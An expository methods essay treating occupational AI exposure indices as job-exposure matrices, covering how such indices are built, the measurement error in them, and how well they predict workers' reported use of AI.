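# Occupational AI Exposure Indices as Job-Exposure Matrices: Measurement Error and Its Correction

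## What is a job-exposure matrix, and in what sense is an AI exposure index one?

Censuses, labour force surveys and health registers usually record a person's job title but very little about their exposures at work. An epidemiologist studying whether silica dust causes lung cancer can learn from these records that a man was a stone cutter, but not how much dust he breathed. Similarly, an economist studying whether artificial intelligence (AI) is changing employment can learn that a woman is a payroll clerk, but not whether she or her employer uses AI. Both researchers usually fill the gap by looking up the occupation in a table and assigning the worker the value listed for it.

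A job-exposure matrix, or JEM, is a table used by occupational epidemiologists, who study how work affects health. It gives each occupation, sometimes by period or region, an estimated level or probability of exposure. An AI exposure index is a similar table used by economists, which scores each occupation on how far AI could do, or is doing, its work. Both tables give every worker in an occupation the same value, which epidemiologists call group-based assignment. Workers with the same job title differ in exposure, so the value is wrong for many of them, and the error carries over into any estimate of how exposure affects people. Epidemiologists have worked on this error since the early 1980s. AI exposure indices are much newer. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, a study that tests several of them against unemployment, dates their emergence to within the last decade.

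### The matrix and its history

A JEM has jobs along one axis and agents along another. An agent is anything at work that might affect health, from asbestos to night shifts. Each cell holds an exposure estimate for one agent in one job. Many matrices add an axis for time, because foundries, for example, were dustier in the 1950s than in the 1990s. Some separate men from women or one industry from another.

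*Job Exposure Matrix*, a review of the method in cancer research, traces the idea to a 1941 handbook of occupational medicine by Reed and Harcourt, which set a list of occupations against a list of hazards. The epidemiologist S. K. Hoar later developed the first matrix to cover substances, job titles and industries systematically. She and her colleagues published their linkage system in 1980, and her article on the method followed in 1983. In *Job-Exposure Matrix*, Descatha, Fadel and colleagues (2022) searched two medical databases and found 1,208 articles, the earliest from 1983. About two thirds concerned chemicals, and cancer was the most studied disease.

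A job-exposure matrix is appealing because it needs only each worker's job title. Hygienists can measure each worker's exposure accurately, but the work is slow and expensive, and they cannot measure past exposures. Questionnaires are cheap, but people misremember, and sick people may try harder than healthy people to recall their exposures. However, Descatha and colleagues note that a matrix cannot account for differences among workers in the same job, and that it performs poorly where the jobs in a study have similar exposures.

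Researchers fill the cells of a job-exposure matrix using expert judgement, workers' own reports and physical measurements, often in combination. Peters, Vienneau and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational Exposure Assessment Tools in Europe*, collected details of 36 matrices for general populations. Of these, 27 used expert assessment, 17 used measurements and 13 used workers' reports.

Some job-exposure matrices rely on expert judgement. In *Development of job-exposure matrices for trichloroethylene, tetrachloroethylene, and formaldehyde in Chinese workplaces*, two epidemiologists independently rated the probability and level of exposure for every combination of chemical, job and period, and the team then calculated how far the two agreed. Other matrices use workers' own reports. A Swedish matrix of psychological demands at work, described in *Occupational Factors and Labor Market Outcomes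 Among Individuals with Sickness Absence*, is based on national surveys. Its builders averaged the answers within each occupation, separately for men and women, and assigned the average to everyone in that occupation, including the great majority who were not surveyed.

### FINJEM and SYN-JEM

The Finnish matrix, FINJEM, is the earliest in the European inventory and served as the base for several later ones. About twenty experts built it in the 1990s for cancer studies that used the Finnish census. It covers 311 occupations, over 80 agents and a series of periods beginning in 1945. Kauppinen, Heikkilä and colleagues adapted it to five Nordic countries and described how in *Construction of job-exposure matrices for the Nordic Occupational Cancer Study (NOCCA)* (2009).

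Each FINJEM cell gives the prevalence of exposure, meaning the share of people in the occupation exposed above a set minimum, and the average level among those people. For Finnish miners and silica dust in 1960–1974, the prevalence is 95% and the level is 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Norwegian and Swedish miners have the same prevalence and half the level. Both Danish values are zero because Denmark had no mines.

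To get one number per worker, researchers multiply prevalence by level. Kauppinen and colleagues acknowledge that this misstates the exposure of many individual workers. If half the people in an occupation work with a solvent at an average of 10 parts per million and the other half never touch it, a study that relies on the matrix treats all of them as having 5 parts per million. That figure is correct as an average for the occupation but badly wrong for most of its members, and the data can't show which workers are exposed.

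They called the Nordic matrices' estimates for 1945–1959 educated guesses because hardly any measurements existed for those years. They cared more about ranking occupations sensibly than about getting each value right. They could not directly test the Nordic matrices, but there was indirect evidence for the Finnish original, which reproduced the known relationship between silica dust and lung cancer when applied to census data.

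SYN-JEM relies mainly on measurements. Peters, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016) built it from 102,306 samples of five substances that cause lung cancer, collected by devices that workers in Europe and Canada wore. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the exposure level for a given job, year and region. The model started from the ratings in an older matrix, where experts had classed every job as having no, low or high exposure. Jobs with fewer than five measurements received the average of similarly rated jobs in the same wider group. The matrix records zero for any job the experts rated as having no exposure, whatever the samples showed, because hygienists often take samples in unusual conditions.

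How much these construction choices matter depends on what one wants to know. *Respirable crystalline silica and lung cancer in community-based studies* (Ohlander, Kromhout and colleagues, 2024) tested four reduced versions of SYN-JEM, which left out the regional estimates, the job estimates, both, or the expert ratings. Each was applied to 16,901 people with lung cancer and 20,965 without. In every version the odds of cancer rose with exposure, from about 1.13 times those of unexposed people in the lowest quarter of exposure to between 1.42 and 1.50 times in the highest. A strong and well-established effect was still detectable with a much simpler matrix. This is encouraging for matrices in general, but less informative about cases where nobody yet knows whether an effect exists.

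### O\*NET as a matrix

Research on job-exposure matrices and research on AI exposure both draw on O\*NET, the US government's database of tasks, abilities and working conditions for more than 800 occupations. Much of the data comes from surveys, which Vergara, Gibb and colleagues (2025) describe in *Extending a COVID-19 Job Exposure Matrix*. Survey staff sample workplaces, then employees in particular occupations there, and each employee completes one of four questionnaires. O\*NET publishes an occupation's results once at least 15 people have responded. For most of the questions used in the paper, the average was 27 respondents per occupation.

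Health researchers used O\*NET as a JEM well before anyone used it to score AI exposure. *Use of O\*NET as a Job Exposure Matrix* (Cifuentes, Boyer et al., 2010) reviewed 28 studies that had used O\*NET exposure estimates to study health or safety, few of which had checked the estimates against another measure of the same exposure. *Using O\*NET to Estimate the Association Between Work Exposures and Chronic Diseases* (Dembe, Yao et al., 2014) linked O\*NET descriptors to people's job titles and found a higher risk of arthritis in occupations that involve kneeling, crouching or moving heavy objects. It recommended the approach when no actual exposure data exist, which is also the situation of most economists who study AI.

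A few publications come close to connecting JEMs with AI exposure indices. *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway* (2021), an article in a journal of occupational medicine, used an economists' score for how routine an occupation's tasks are as the exposure in a cohort of all Norwegian employees. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) compares O\*NET's measures of working conditions with AI exposure scores, and warns that agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks because both draw on O\*NET. However, no publication in either field appears to work out the comparison between JEMs and AI exposure indices in full. What follows is therefore an interpretation, and its validity depends on how well the parts of the two match.

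### How AI indices fill their cells

An AI exposure index is a job-exposure matrix with a single agent, AI, and researchers have used at least five methods to assign its exposure values. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review and compare measures based on several of these methods.

The best-known AI exposure indices rate tasks. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI led by Tyna Eloundou had both people and a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, judge whether an LLM could help substantially with each task that O\*NET lists for each occupation. *The risks and bottlenecks to automation in employment in Argentina* reports their headline estimate that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. A successor, *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026), has seven LLMs rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET under one set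 of instructions. These ratings are expert judgement in the JEM sense, but unusually, the expert may be an LLM rating exposure to LLMs.

A second family of indices is based on abilities. Edward Felten and his colleagues linked applications of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities that AI applications also have. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* extended this measure to 23 countries and found that 82% of highly educated workers were in the more exposed half of occupations in 2012, compared with 16% of workers with little education. The closest parallel in health research is Dembe and colleagues' use of O\*NET's descriptors for bending and kneeling. Both methods infer exposure from a description of the work rather than of the agent.

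Michael Webb's index scores an occupation by how much the text describing its tasks overlaps with the text of AI patents. *Follow the money* uses startups instead. It paired the description of each funded AI startup with that of each O\*NET occupation and asked an LLM whether the startup's product could help replace people in some of the occupation's tasks. An occupation's score is the share of startups for which the LLM answered yes. These measures record what inventors and investors are aiming at. The Nordic team used comparable evidence when it consulted information on which industries used which chemicals. Such evidence can show that an agent exists and where it might be present, but not how many people in an occupation are exposed to it.

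Chat-log measures most resemble air sampling. Their builders sort conversations with one AI product into work tasks and add up the tasks by occupation. The data record actual use, which raters cannot supply. But the people in the logs chose that product and are not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) argue in *Who Uses AI* that scores from such logs mix how well AI suits a task with which occupations the product's users come from. Hygienists have faced the same problem with workplace measurements. Kauppinen and colleagues did not use measurements directly when they came only from problem workplaces or heavily exposed workers, and Peters, Vermeulen and colleagues adjusted for the problem by recording whether each sample was representative or a worst case.

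Researchers can also survey workers about whether they use generative AI at work and give each occupation the share who say yes. This share is called adoption, and it corresponds to the Swedish matrix of job demands. Some indices combine methods. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* (2025) combines LLM ratings of tasks with British workers' reports of how important each task is in their job, because indices based on O\*NET treat every job in an occupation as the same bundle of tasks.

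### From a task list to a regression

Suppose the database lists ten equally important tasks for payroll clerks. Raters judge that an LLM alone would save a lot of time on four of them, such as answering employees' questions about deductions. On another four, it would do so only with extra software, such as a connection to the company's accounts. It would not help with the remaining two. If the index gives full credit for the first four tasks and half credit for the next four, the occupation's score is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6. The index's builders chose the half credit, and what the score measures is a separate question.

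The researcher then uses occupation codes to match the scores to a survey of, say, 50,000 workers, of whom 200 are payroll clerks. If the survey and the index use different occupation codes, she needs a conversion table, which will put some people in the wrong occupation. All 200 clerks receive a score of 0.6, even though one works for a firm that forbids AI, another uses it every day, and a third has just trained the system that will do half her job.

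Finally, she runs a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with the score while holding other recorded facts, such as age and schooling, constant. She might find that after ChatGPT appeared, employment fell by one percentage point more for each extra 0.1 of exposure. This estimate compares occupations with one another, not clerks who use AI with clerks who don't, because the data don't record who uses it. The 50,000 workers also provide less information than a sample of that size normally would, because they have only a few hundred different scores among them.

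The choice of exposure scores can change a study's results. When Yin and Ogut changed only the platform whose logs supplied the scores, the estimated effect on employment after ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9.

### Four kinds of error

Epidemiologists classify the error in an exposure value as classical or Berkson, depending on how it relates to the true value, and as differential or non-differential, depending on whether it relates to the outcome under study.

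Classical error scatters the measured value around the true one. For example, a payroll clerk who used AI for five hours last week might report three hours if asked on one day and seven if asked on another. Errors like this tend to make an effect look smaller than it is, because some of the measured differences between people are only noise.

With Berkson error, by contrast, the true values vary around the assigned value. Every payroll clerk is assigned five hours of AI use because that is the correct average for the occupation, but the first clerk uses AI for zero hours, the second for three and the third for twelve. Assigning everyone a correct average does less harm in some analyses than one might expect.

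A JEM usually contains both classical and Berkson error. *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* (2025) describes this combination for a matrix of measured agents. The estimate in a cell may differ from the occupation's true average. This is classical error, and it is called shared because it is the same for everyone in the occupation. Each worker's departure from the true average is Berkson error, which is specific to that worker. If 27 O\*NET respondents happen to come from unusually modern offices, for example, the value is off for every payroll clerk in the country, and surveying more payroll clerks about their wages will not reduce this error.

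Non-differential error is unrelated to the outcome. For example, a coder might mistake one in twenty accounts clerks for payroll clerks, equally often among people who later lost their jobs and people who kept them. Her errors would tend to make the difference in job loss between the two occupations look smaller than it is.

Differential error depends on the outcome. If researchers survey people about a workplace after layoffs, those who lost their jobs may recall more mentions of AI than those who stayed, and AI would then seem linked to job loss even if it had played no part. A job-exposure matrix has an advantage here because its values do not come from the people whose outcomes the researcher is studying. *Mental health problems and suicidal behaviors in person-related work*, a Swedish register study, describes its matrix as reducing reporting bias while probably adding non-differential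 error. An AI exposure index may lack this advantage if its scores are built from usage, because usage may itself respond to what is happening in an occupation.

### Where the comparison is loose

Silica dust only harms the lungs, whereas AI can make one worker more productive and a colleague unnecessary. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* notes that the gains are often largest for less experienced workers, which may also allow firms to keep up output with fewer new hires. An occupation's average outcome could then stay flat while some workers gained and others were never hired. Merola, Ernst and colleagues, in *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a brief for the International Labour Organization, accordingly warn against reading exposure scores as predictions of job losses, productivity gains or the need for retraining.

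The meaning of "exposure" also varies. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, review AI as a workplace hazard and define exposure as the use of AI together with its impact or influence on workers. This definition suits a catalogue of hazards, but not a study of AI's effects on workers, because it counts those effects as part of the exposure.

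Exposure to AI also depends partly on workers' own choices. A stone cutter can choose whether to wear a mask, but not how much quartz is in the stone. Many office workers decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may be more ambitious or more comfortable with computers, traits that affect pay whether or not they use AI. Group-based assignment has an advantage here, because an occupation's score ignores each person's choice. However, a clerk can lose her job to software she has never used. The Nordic experts faced a milder version of this problem with people who breathed fumes from a colleague's welding. They could not include these bystanders in the matrix, because they often did not know which occupations the bystanders were in.

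Builders of a JEM can check whether their table reproduces a relationship that medicine has already established, such as the one between silica and lung cancer. If it doesn't, they know something is wrong with the table. AI exposure indices can't be checked this way either, because there is no agreed effect of AI on employment. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* tests indices by how well they predict unemployment, which is useful for forecasting. This test is a weaker check on whether an index measures exposure, because an index could predict well by picking out occupations that were losing jobs for other reasons, and an accurate index would predict nothing if AI had not yet put anyone out of work.

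Finally, AI capabilities change faster than workplace dust levels. FINJEM could treat 1960 to 1984 as a single period, although the Nordic team later split it. In SYN-JEM, the steepest yearly decline in exposure before any ban was about 11%, for asbestos. An index made in 2023 describes the AI of that year and the software people then expected to be built around it. Applying it to workers in 2026 is like using a job-exposure matrix with a single period for the whole century. The index in *Who Counts as Exposed* is designed so that others can re-estimate it as models change, which would in effect give it a time axis.

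## What do the numbers in an AI exposure index stand for?

FINJEM's silica levels are in milligrams per cubic metre of air. The payroll clerks in the earlier example have an AI exposure score of 0.6, but it is harder to say what that number measures. It helps to distinguish, as epidemiologists do, the probability that a worker in a job is exposed, the intensity of exposure among those who are, and its duration, in hours a week or years of employment. Descatha and colleagues note that matrices vary widely in which of these they include, and that the choice often depends on the available data.

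### Separate and merged columns

FINJEM keeps prevalence and level in separate columns, so a researcher can see whether an occupation's average comes from a few heavily exposed workers or many lightly exposed ones. Some matrices merge the two. Descatha and colleagues describe one for substances that cause asthma, in which three experts graded each job as high, medium or unexposed. "Medium" covers jobs with either a low-to-moderate probability of exposure or a low intensity. A job in which a few people handle a strong irritant can therefore get the same grade as one in which everybody is exposed to a little of it.

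Other matrices report more factors. *Capturing occupational risk of airborne disease* (Oude Hengel, Peters and colleagues, 2025) gives each occupation a separate score from 1 to 3 on each of five factors, including weekly hours on site and the number of contacts.

### The Eloundou rubric

The most widely used AI scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Their raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and an LLM that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year unless the worker supplied it. The raters then put each task into one of four classes:

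- E0, no exposure: the LLM would not halve the time the task takes at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: the LLM alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, would at least halve the time.
- E2, exposure through applications: the LLM alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.
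- E3, exposure through images: the saving depends on a system that can also read or create images.

Eloundou and colleagues combined E3 with E2 in all their analyses. They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and said they chose it partly because raters could apply it easily. The threshold also removes most of the information about the intensity of exposure. If an LLM cuts a two-hour task to 70 minutes, the task counts as unexposed, while cuts to 60 minutes and to two minutes count as equal exposure.

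They summarised each occupation in three ways. Alpha is the share of its tasks in E1. Beta adds half the share in E2, and zeta adds the whole of it. The payroll clerks had four tasks in E1, four in E2 and two in E0, so their alpha is 0.4, their beta is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and their zeta is 0.8. Two other invented occupations with ten tasks each have the same beta:

| Invented occupation | E1 tasks | E2 tasks | E0 tasks | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
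|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Proofreader | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Claims handler | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A chatbot could already speed up most of the proofreader's work, but most of the claims handler's exposure depends on software that may not exist. Many employment studies use only beta, which is the same for all three occupations.

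The calculation above treats all ten tasks as equally important. Eloundou and colleagues usually gave double weight to tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" to an occupation. If seven of the clerk's tasks were core, including all four in E1, two in E2 and one in E0, the weights would total 17 and beta would be (8 + 0.5 × 6)/17, or about 0.65. These weights only roughly approximate working time. The team conceded that ignoring how much a task matters to an occupation gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. *Who Counts as Exposed* instead derives each task's share of the job from O\*NET survey answers about how often workers do it.

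Beta is a weighted share of an occupation's tasks, assuming that every worker has access to the technology. It does not measure how likely a particular clerk is to use AI, and it gives almost no information about how much time she would save. If tasks are weighted by time, beta reflects the part of the working week in which AI could help, rather than the hours in which it actually helps.

### What multiplying probability by intensity does

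Burstyn, Lavoué and van Tongeren (2012), in *Aggregation of exposure level and probability into a single metric*, examined how multiplying prevalence by level affects a study's results. They assumed that the matrix had both figures exactly right, and that each worker was either unexposed or had a level drawn from a skewed distribution with a few very high values. Using the product still introduced systematic and differential errors. In simulated cohort studies, the resulting bias could make an effect look larger than it was, although exposure error is commonly expected only to weaken associations.

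Occupations with the same product of prevalence and level can have very different average risks. Suppose a solvent doubles the risk of a disease for every additional 10 parts per million. In one occupation everyone breathes 5 parts per million, in another half the workers breathe 10, and in a third one worker in ten breathes 50. The product is 5 in all three, but the average risk relative to unexposed people is about 1.4 in the first, 1.5 in the second and 4.1 in the third, because risk climbs steeply at high exposure.

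Hygienists often report the geometric mean, which gives less weight to high values than the arithmetic mean does. For three workers exposed to 1, 10 and 100 units, the arithmetic mean is 37 and the geometric mean is 10. A study that uses the geometric mean underestimates the dose that led to the observed disease, and so overestimates the harm per unit. Burstyn and colleagues found less bias with the arithmetic mean, and also when occupations with a higher prevalence of exposure had higher exposure levels.

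They then simulated a case-control study of radiation exposure and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The bias was away from zero in two of the three situations they tried, and the estimates were less precise. Because the effect depends so much on the structure of the data, they advised researchers to simulate it when planning a study. Their evidence is theoretical and simulated, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often this has happened in published studies.

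### The half weight in beta

Whether beta shares this fault depends on how one interprets its half weight, which Eloundou and colleagues introduced because using AI through additional software requires investment. The weight could be read as a probability, meaning that half of the clerks work for employers that have bought the software. AI could then help with 80% of those clerks' tasks and 40% of the other clerks' tasks, and 0.6 would be the average of two different groups, much as in the solvent example.

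An occupation's average exposure can mislead if the effect on jobs is not proportional to exposure. Suppose employers cut payroll staff only once AI can help with three quarters of the work. If half the clerks are past that point, they are at risk, but an average of 0.6 suggests that none are. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) cites a similar model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which employment may respond only when AI has reached all of a job's tasks to some degree.

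The analogy with FINJEM is incomplete because FINJEM's prevalence estimates something hygienists could in principle count. *Who Counts as Exposed* describes the half weight as "not an empirical quantity" and treats it as a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today. This treatment is right for an index of potential. To describe present exposure, researchers could replace the half weight with the share of employers that have the software, although that share would differ between occupations and change over time.

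The paper also shows how much the weight given to tool-dependent tasks affects the number of workers counted as exposed. With the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 if the weight is 0, 36.2 million if it is 0.5, and 74.1 million if it is 1. With the paper's own newer ratings, before any adjustment to usage data, the range is narrower, from 13.9 to 48.7 million. The 2023 ratings class 41.4% of tasks as tool-dependent, compared with 12% to 24% for the newer raters.

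### How "observed exposure" is built

Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure index, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes account of usage as well as capability. It starts from the 2023 ratings and drops every task with a beta below 0.5, then every task that appears fewer than 100 times in Claude's work-related traffic. Each remaining task gets a value between 0.5 and 1, depending on how far people hand it over to Claude (automation) rather than work through it with Claude (augmentation). Traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, counts as automation. The index averages the values over all of an occupation's tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time each one takes.

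Eight of the payroll clerk's ten tasks pass the first filter. Suppose three of them also pass the second. The first appears only in traffic from companies' software and gets a value of 1. The second appears only in back-and-forth conversations and gets 0.5. The third appears in 600 conversations, 200 of them automated, and 200 times in traffic from software. Its automated share is (200 + 200)/800, or 0.5, so its value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If all ten tasks take equal time, the occupation's score is 2.25/10, or about 0.23, compared with a beta of 0.6.

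Observed exposure gives a task that appears 100 times the same credit as one that appears 100,000 times, so it does not measure how many clerks use AI. The score is the product of how much of the work AI touches and how fully it automates that work, so very different situations can have the same score. An occupation in which AI fully automates half the work and never touches the rest scores 0.5, and so does one in which people use AI as an assistant on every task. Employers could reasonably cut staff in the first case and keep everyone in the second. Another Anthropic measure, described in Anthropic's *Economic Research*, also weights tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them.

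Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgement calls at every step, but report that the ranking of occupations hardly changed under the many alternatives they tried. A stable ranking is good support for their main analysis, which compares the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure. It is weaker support for a study that estimates the effect of each extra 0.1 of exposure, because that estimate also depends on the distances between scores.

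### The time axis

Because FINJEM and SYN-JEM track exposure over time, epidemiologists can use them to add up exposure over a career. By FINJEM's figures, a Finnish miner who worked from 1960 to 1974 was exposed to an average of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 milligrams of silica per cubic metre, or 2.85 milligram-years over the 15 years. Most AI exposure indices give a payroll clerk the same score in 2023 and in 2026, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish three years of growing exposure from a few months.

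Some of the 2023 ratings are also out of date. The original rubric's E2 examples include summarising documents longer than 2,000 words and finding recent facts on the internet, both of which a current chatbot can do without extra software. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) therefore redefines E1 for a system that can use a web browser and ordinary office software. If two of the payroll clerk's four E2 tasks have moved to E1, her beta is now 0.7. The proofreader had no E2 tasks, so his is still 0.6. Because the error in the old scores differs by occupation, a researcher cannot correct them by adding a constant.

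Massenkoff and McCrory's index depends on the 2023 ratings, which they note reflect the LLMs of that time. It combines those ratings with usage from August and November 2025, and they apply the result to unemployment figures going back to 2016. A task that raters judged unexposed in 2023 does not count toward the index, however often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks make up only about 3% of Claude usage, so this rule has excluded little so far. It will exclude more if AI becomes useful for work that seemed out of reach in 2023.

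The index in *Who Counts as Exposed* is updated on a schedule. Each update produces a dated release, and old releases are kept so that users can compare any two task by task. To save computing, the models re-rate a task only when its five most relevant news or research passages change. A task that journalists and researchers seldom write about could therefore keep an old rating while the technology advances.

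When an index is rescored, its scores can change because AI has changed or because the method has. The version of this index that its builders adjusted to Claude usage scores court reporters at 0.21, down from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings, and paralegals at 0.86, up from 0.53. AI has surely not become worse at transcribing speech since 2023. The newer ratings use a different rubric, different LLM raters and a different prompt, and the builders warn that comparisons with the 2023 scores mix the effects of all three. SYN-JEM's statistical model includes the sampling and analytical methods behind each measurement, which helps to separate changes in dust from changes in equipment. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to have the same raters judge the systems of 2023 and 2026 under the same instructions.

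Usage data have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations continuously and publishes monthly figures, whereas its earlier reports each sampled seven days. Over the same year, usage shifted from conversations towards long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision. A rise in an occupation's measured usage could come from more use, new products or the new sampling.

### Capability and usage as different questions

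Capability scores can identify occupations where AI could matter before anyone in them has adopted it, which is useful for planning training or deciding where to look for effects. They can also overstate present exposure. The 2023 ratings classify authorising drug refills as a task an LLM could speed up on its own. Massenkoff and McCrory agree with the rating but have never seen Claude perform the task, and they list legal constraints and human checking among the reasons usage can fall short of capability.

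Usage scores are suited to studying whether AI has already changed a job. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings suggest that LLMs could help with 94% of tasks, while Massenkoff and McCrory find that Claude covers 33%. The second figure would be more relevant to whether workers' use of AI had reduced employment in these occupations. But Claude usage can also be low because people use another product, as lawyers with specialised services may do.

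Massenkoff and McCrory offer some evidence for their usage score. US government forecasts of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, but are unrelated to beta. The relationship is slight, as they say, and it shows that the score agrees with the forecasts, not that exposure affects jobs.

A study of hiring may need both kinds of score, in separate columns. One employer may stop recruiting payroll clerks because AI lets its current staff do more work, and another because it expects to buy software next year that will do most of the job. AI use would be high in the first firm and zero in the second.

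## How well does an occupation's score predict what its workers do?

If an AI exposure index works as a job-exposure matrix should, people in high-scoring occupations will use AI more than people in low-scoring ones. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared six exposure scores with the AI use that workers reported in a large US survey. The better scores rank occupations by AI use fairly well, but none of them helps much in identifying which workers within an occupation use AI.

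### The Real-Time Population Survey

The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. Many of its questions come word for word from the government's main labour force survey, so that researchers can compare the two. It has included questions about generative AI since August 2024 and about the use of AI for particular tasks since August 2025. Bick and colleagues pooled the waves from August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. Each wave had about 5,000 respondents, and 14,655 of the 19,030 people in the pooled sample had a job.

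Respondents typed in their job title and picked the closest match from a list of suggestions. For those who found no match, a program proposed the five most likely occupations. About 4% of workers rejected all five, and the researchers dropped these workers.

O\*NET lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, too many for one questionnaire, so the survey showed each worker only the ten that O\*NET rates most important for their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did in their own job, and those who used generative AI then ticked the ones they regularly used it for.

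On average, workers ticked only 4.7 of the ten activities. Some may have hurried through the list, but the figure also suggests that people with the same job title do rather different work. The payroll clerks' score of 0.6 assumes that every clerk does all ten tasks. The score of a clerk who did only five could range from 0.3, if she did the two that AI can't help with and three that need extra software, to 0.9, if she did the four that a chatbot can speed up and one that needs extra software.

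The survey's main adoption figure is the share of workers who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which was 45% by May 2026. The survey defined generative AI in one sentence and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. A person who drafts one email a month with a chatbot counts the same as one who uses it all day, so adoption corresponds to the prevalence column in FINJEM rather than the level column. The survey also records hours of use, but the comparison with exposure scores uses the yes-or-no answer.

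The respondents belong to a commercial panel of about 15 million people who are paid to take surveys. They may be more at ease with computers than other people in their occupations, and weighting the sample by age, education, income and occupation can't fully correct for that. However, the survey agrees well with government data on earnings and industry, which the researchers did not use to choose the sample. Its estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey that drew addresses at random. These checks support the national totals more than the estimates for groups such as construction workers, few of whom may join online panels.

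### Ranking occupations

Bick and colleagues calculated the share of workers in each detailed occupation who use generative AI at work, then measured how much of the variation in these shares each exposure score explained. If a score explained 100%, every occupation would fall on a straight line, with adoption rising with exposure. Three of the scores are alpha, beta and zeta from *GPTs are GPTs*, which give tasks that need extra software a weight of zero, a half and one, respectively. The others are Felten's index of abilities, Webb's index of patents, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2018 index of how suitable an occupation's work is for machine learning.

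| Exposure score | Correlation with adoption | Variation between occupations explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, abilities | 0.73 | 52.9% |
| Zeta | 0.70 | 49.6% |
| Beta | 0.63 | 40.2% |
| Webb, patents | 0.48 | 22.8% |
| Alpha | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| Brynjolfsson, machine learning | 0.08 | 0.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the range as 5% to 53%, which excludes the machine-learning index. That index explains less than 1%, so it has almost no relationship with the use of generative AI. The omission matters little for the paper's argument, but readers could wrongly take 5% as the minimum for published indices of AI exposure.

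The best score explains 53% of the variation in adoption. Most of the rest must be real differences between occupations, because random error in the survey explains little of it. Occupations' adoption rates in November 2025 correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with their rates in the other three waves. By a standard formula for the reliability of an average, correlations of that size mean that about 95% of the variation in rates pooled over four waves is stable. That figure is slightly too high, because the correlations cover only occupations with at least ten respondents in each wave, whereas the comparison with exposure scores includes any occupation with at least 20 in total.

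Alpha barely predicts adoption, and zeta predicts it better than beta does. This fits the view that much of the software people had to imagine in 2023 now exists. Researchers who want a score for 2025 and 2026 therefore have some reason to prefer zeta to beta, with its half weight.

Felten's index predicts adoption best, even though it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. One explanation is that it separates desk work sharply from manual work, and generative AI has mostly spread through desk work. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) gives some support for this. It summarises 232 O\*NET attributes in a single number, without using any information about AI. The number is high for occupations that call for reading and working with computers and low for those that call for strength and dexterity, and its rank correlation with Felten's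 index is 0.91. An exposure score could therefore predict adoption quite well without measuring anything specific to AI, and it would also pick up anything else that affects office workers differently from manual workers.

The weak result for the 2018 index is similar to one in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which scores occupations for successive stages of AI and compares the scores with adoption rates from the same survey. Exposure to pre-generative machine learning did not explain who uses generative AI. The change in an occupation's exposure since then predicted adoption better than the level of exposure did. In JEM terms, the two stages are different agents, so a matrix for one cannot be used for the other.

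Evidence from Denmark supports the same conclusion, although the indices rank differently. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, linked surveys of firms in 2023 and 2024 to official records of the occupations each firm employs. Indices based on assessments of AI's abilities, including Felten's, were better predictors of which firms had adopted AI than Webb's patent-based index or the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. The study's main definition of AI covers technologies such as machine learning, machine vision and voice recognition, which may be why scores designed for LLMs did less well. The best index therefore depends on the kind of AI being studied.

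### Two less favourable comparisons

Ogut and Yin found a much weaker link between exposure and use. They combined four LLMs' ratings of O\*NET tasks with Felten's index to remove errors peculiar to any one source, then compared the result with worker-reported AI use in 333 occupations from the 2024 module of the Real-Time Population Survey. The rank correlation was 0.28. The ordinary correlation was 0.22, which means the combined index accounted for about 5% of the variation in reported use.

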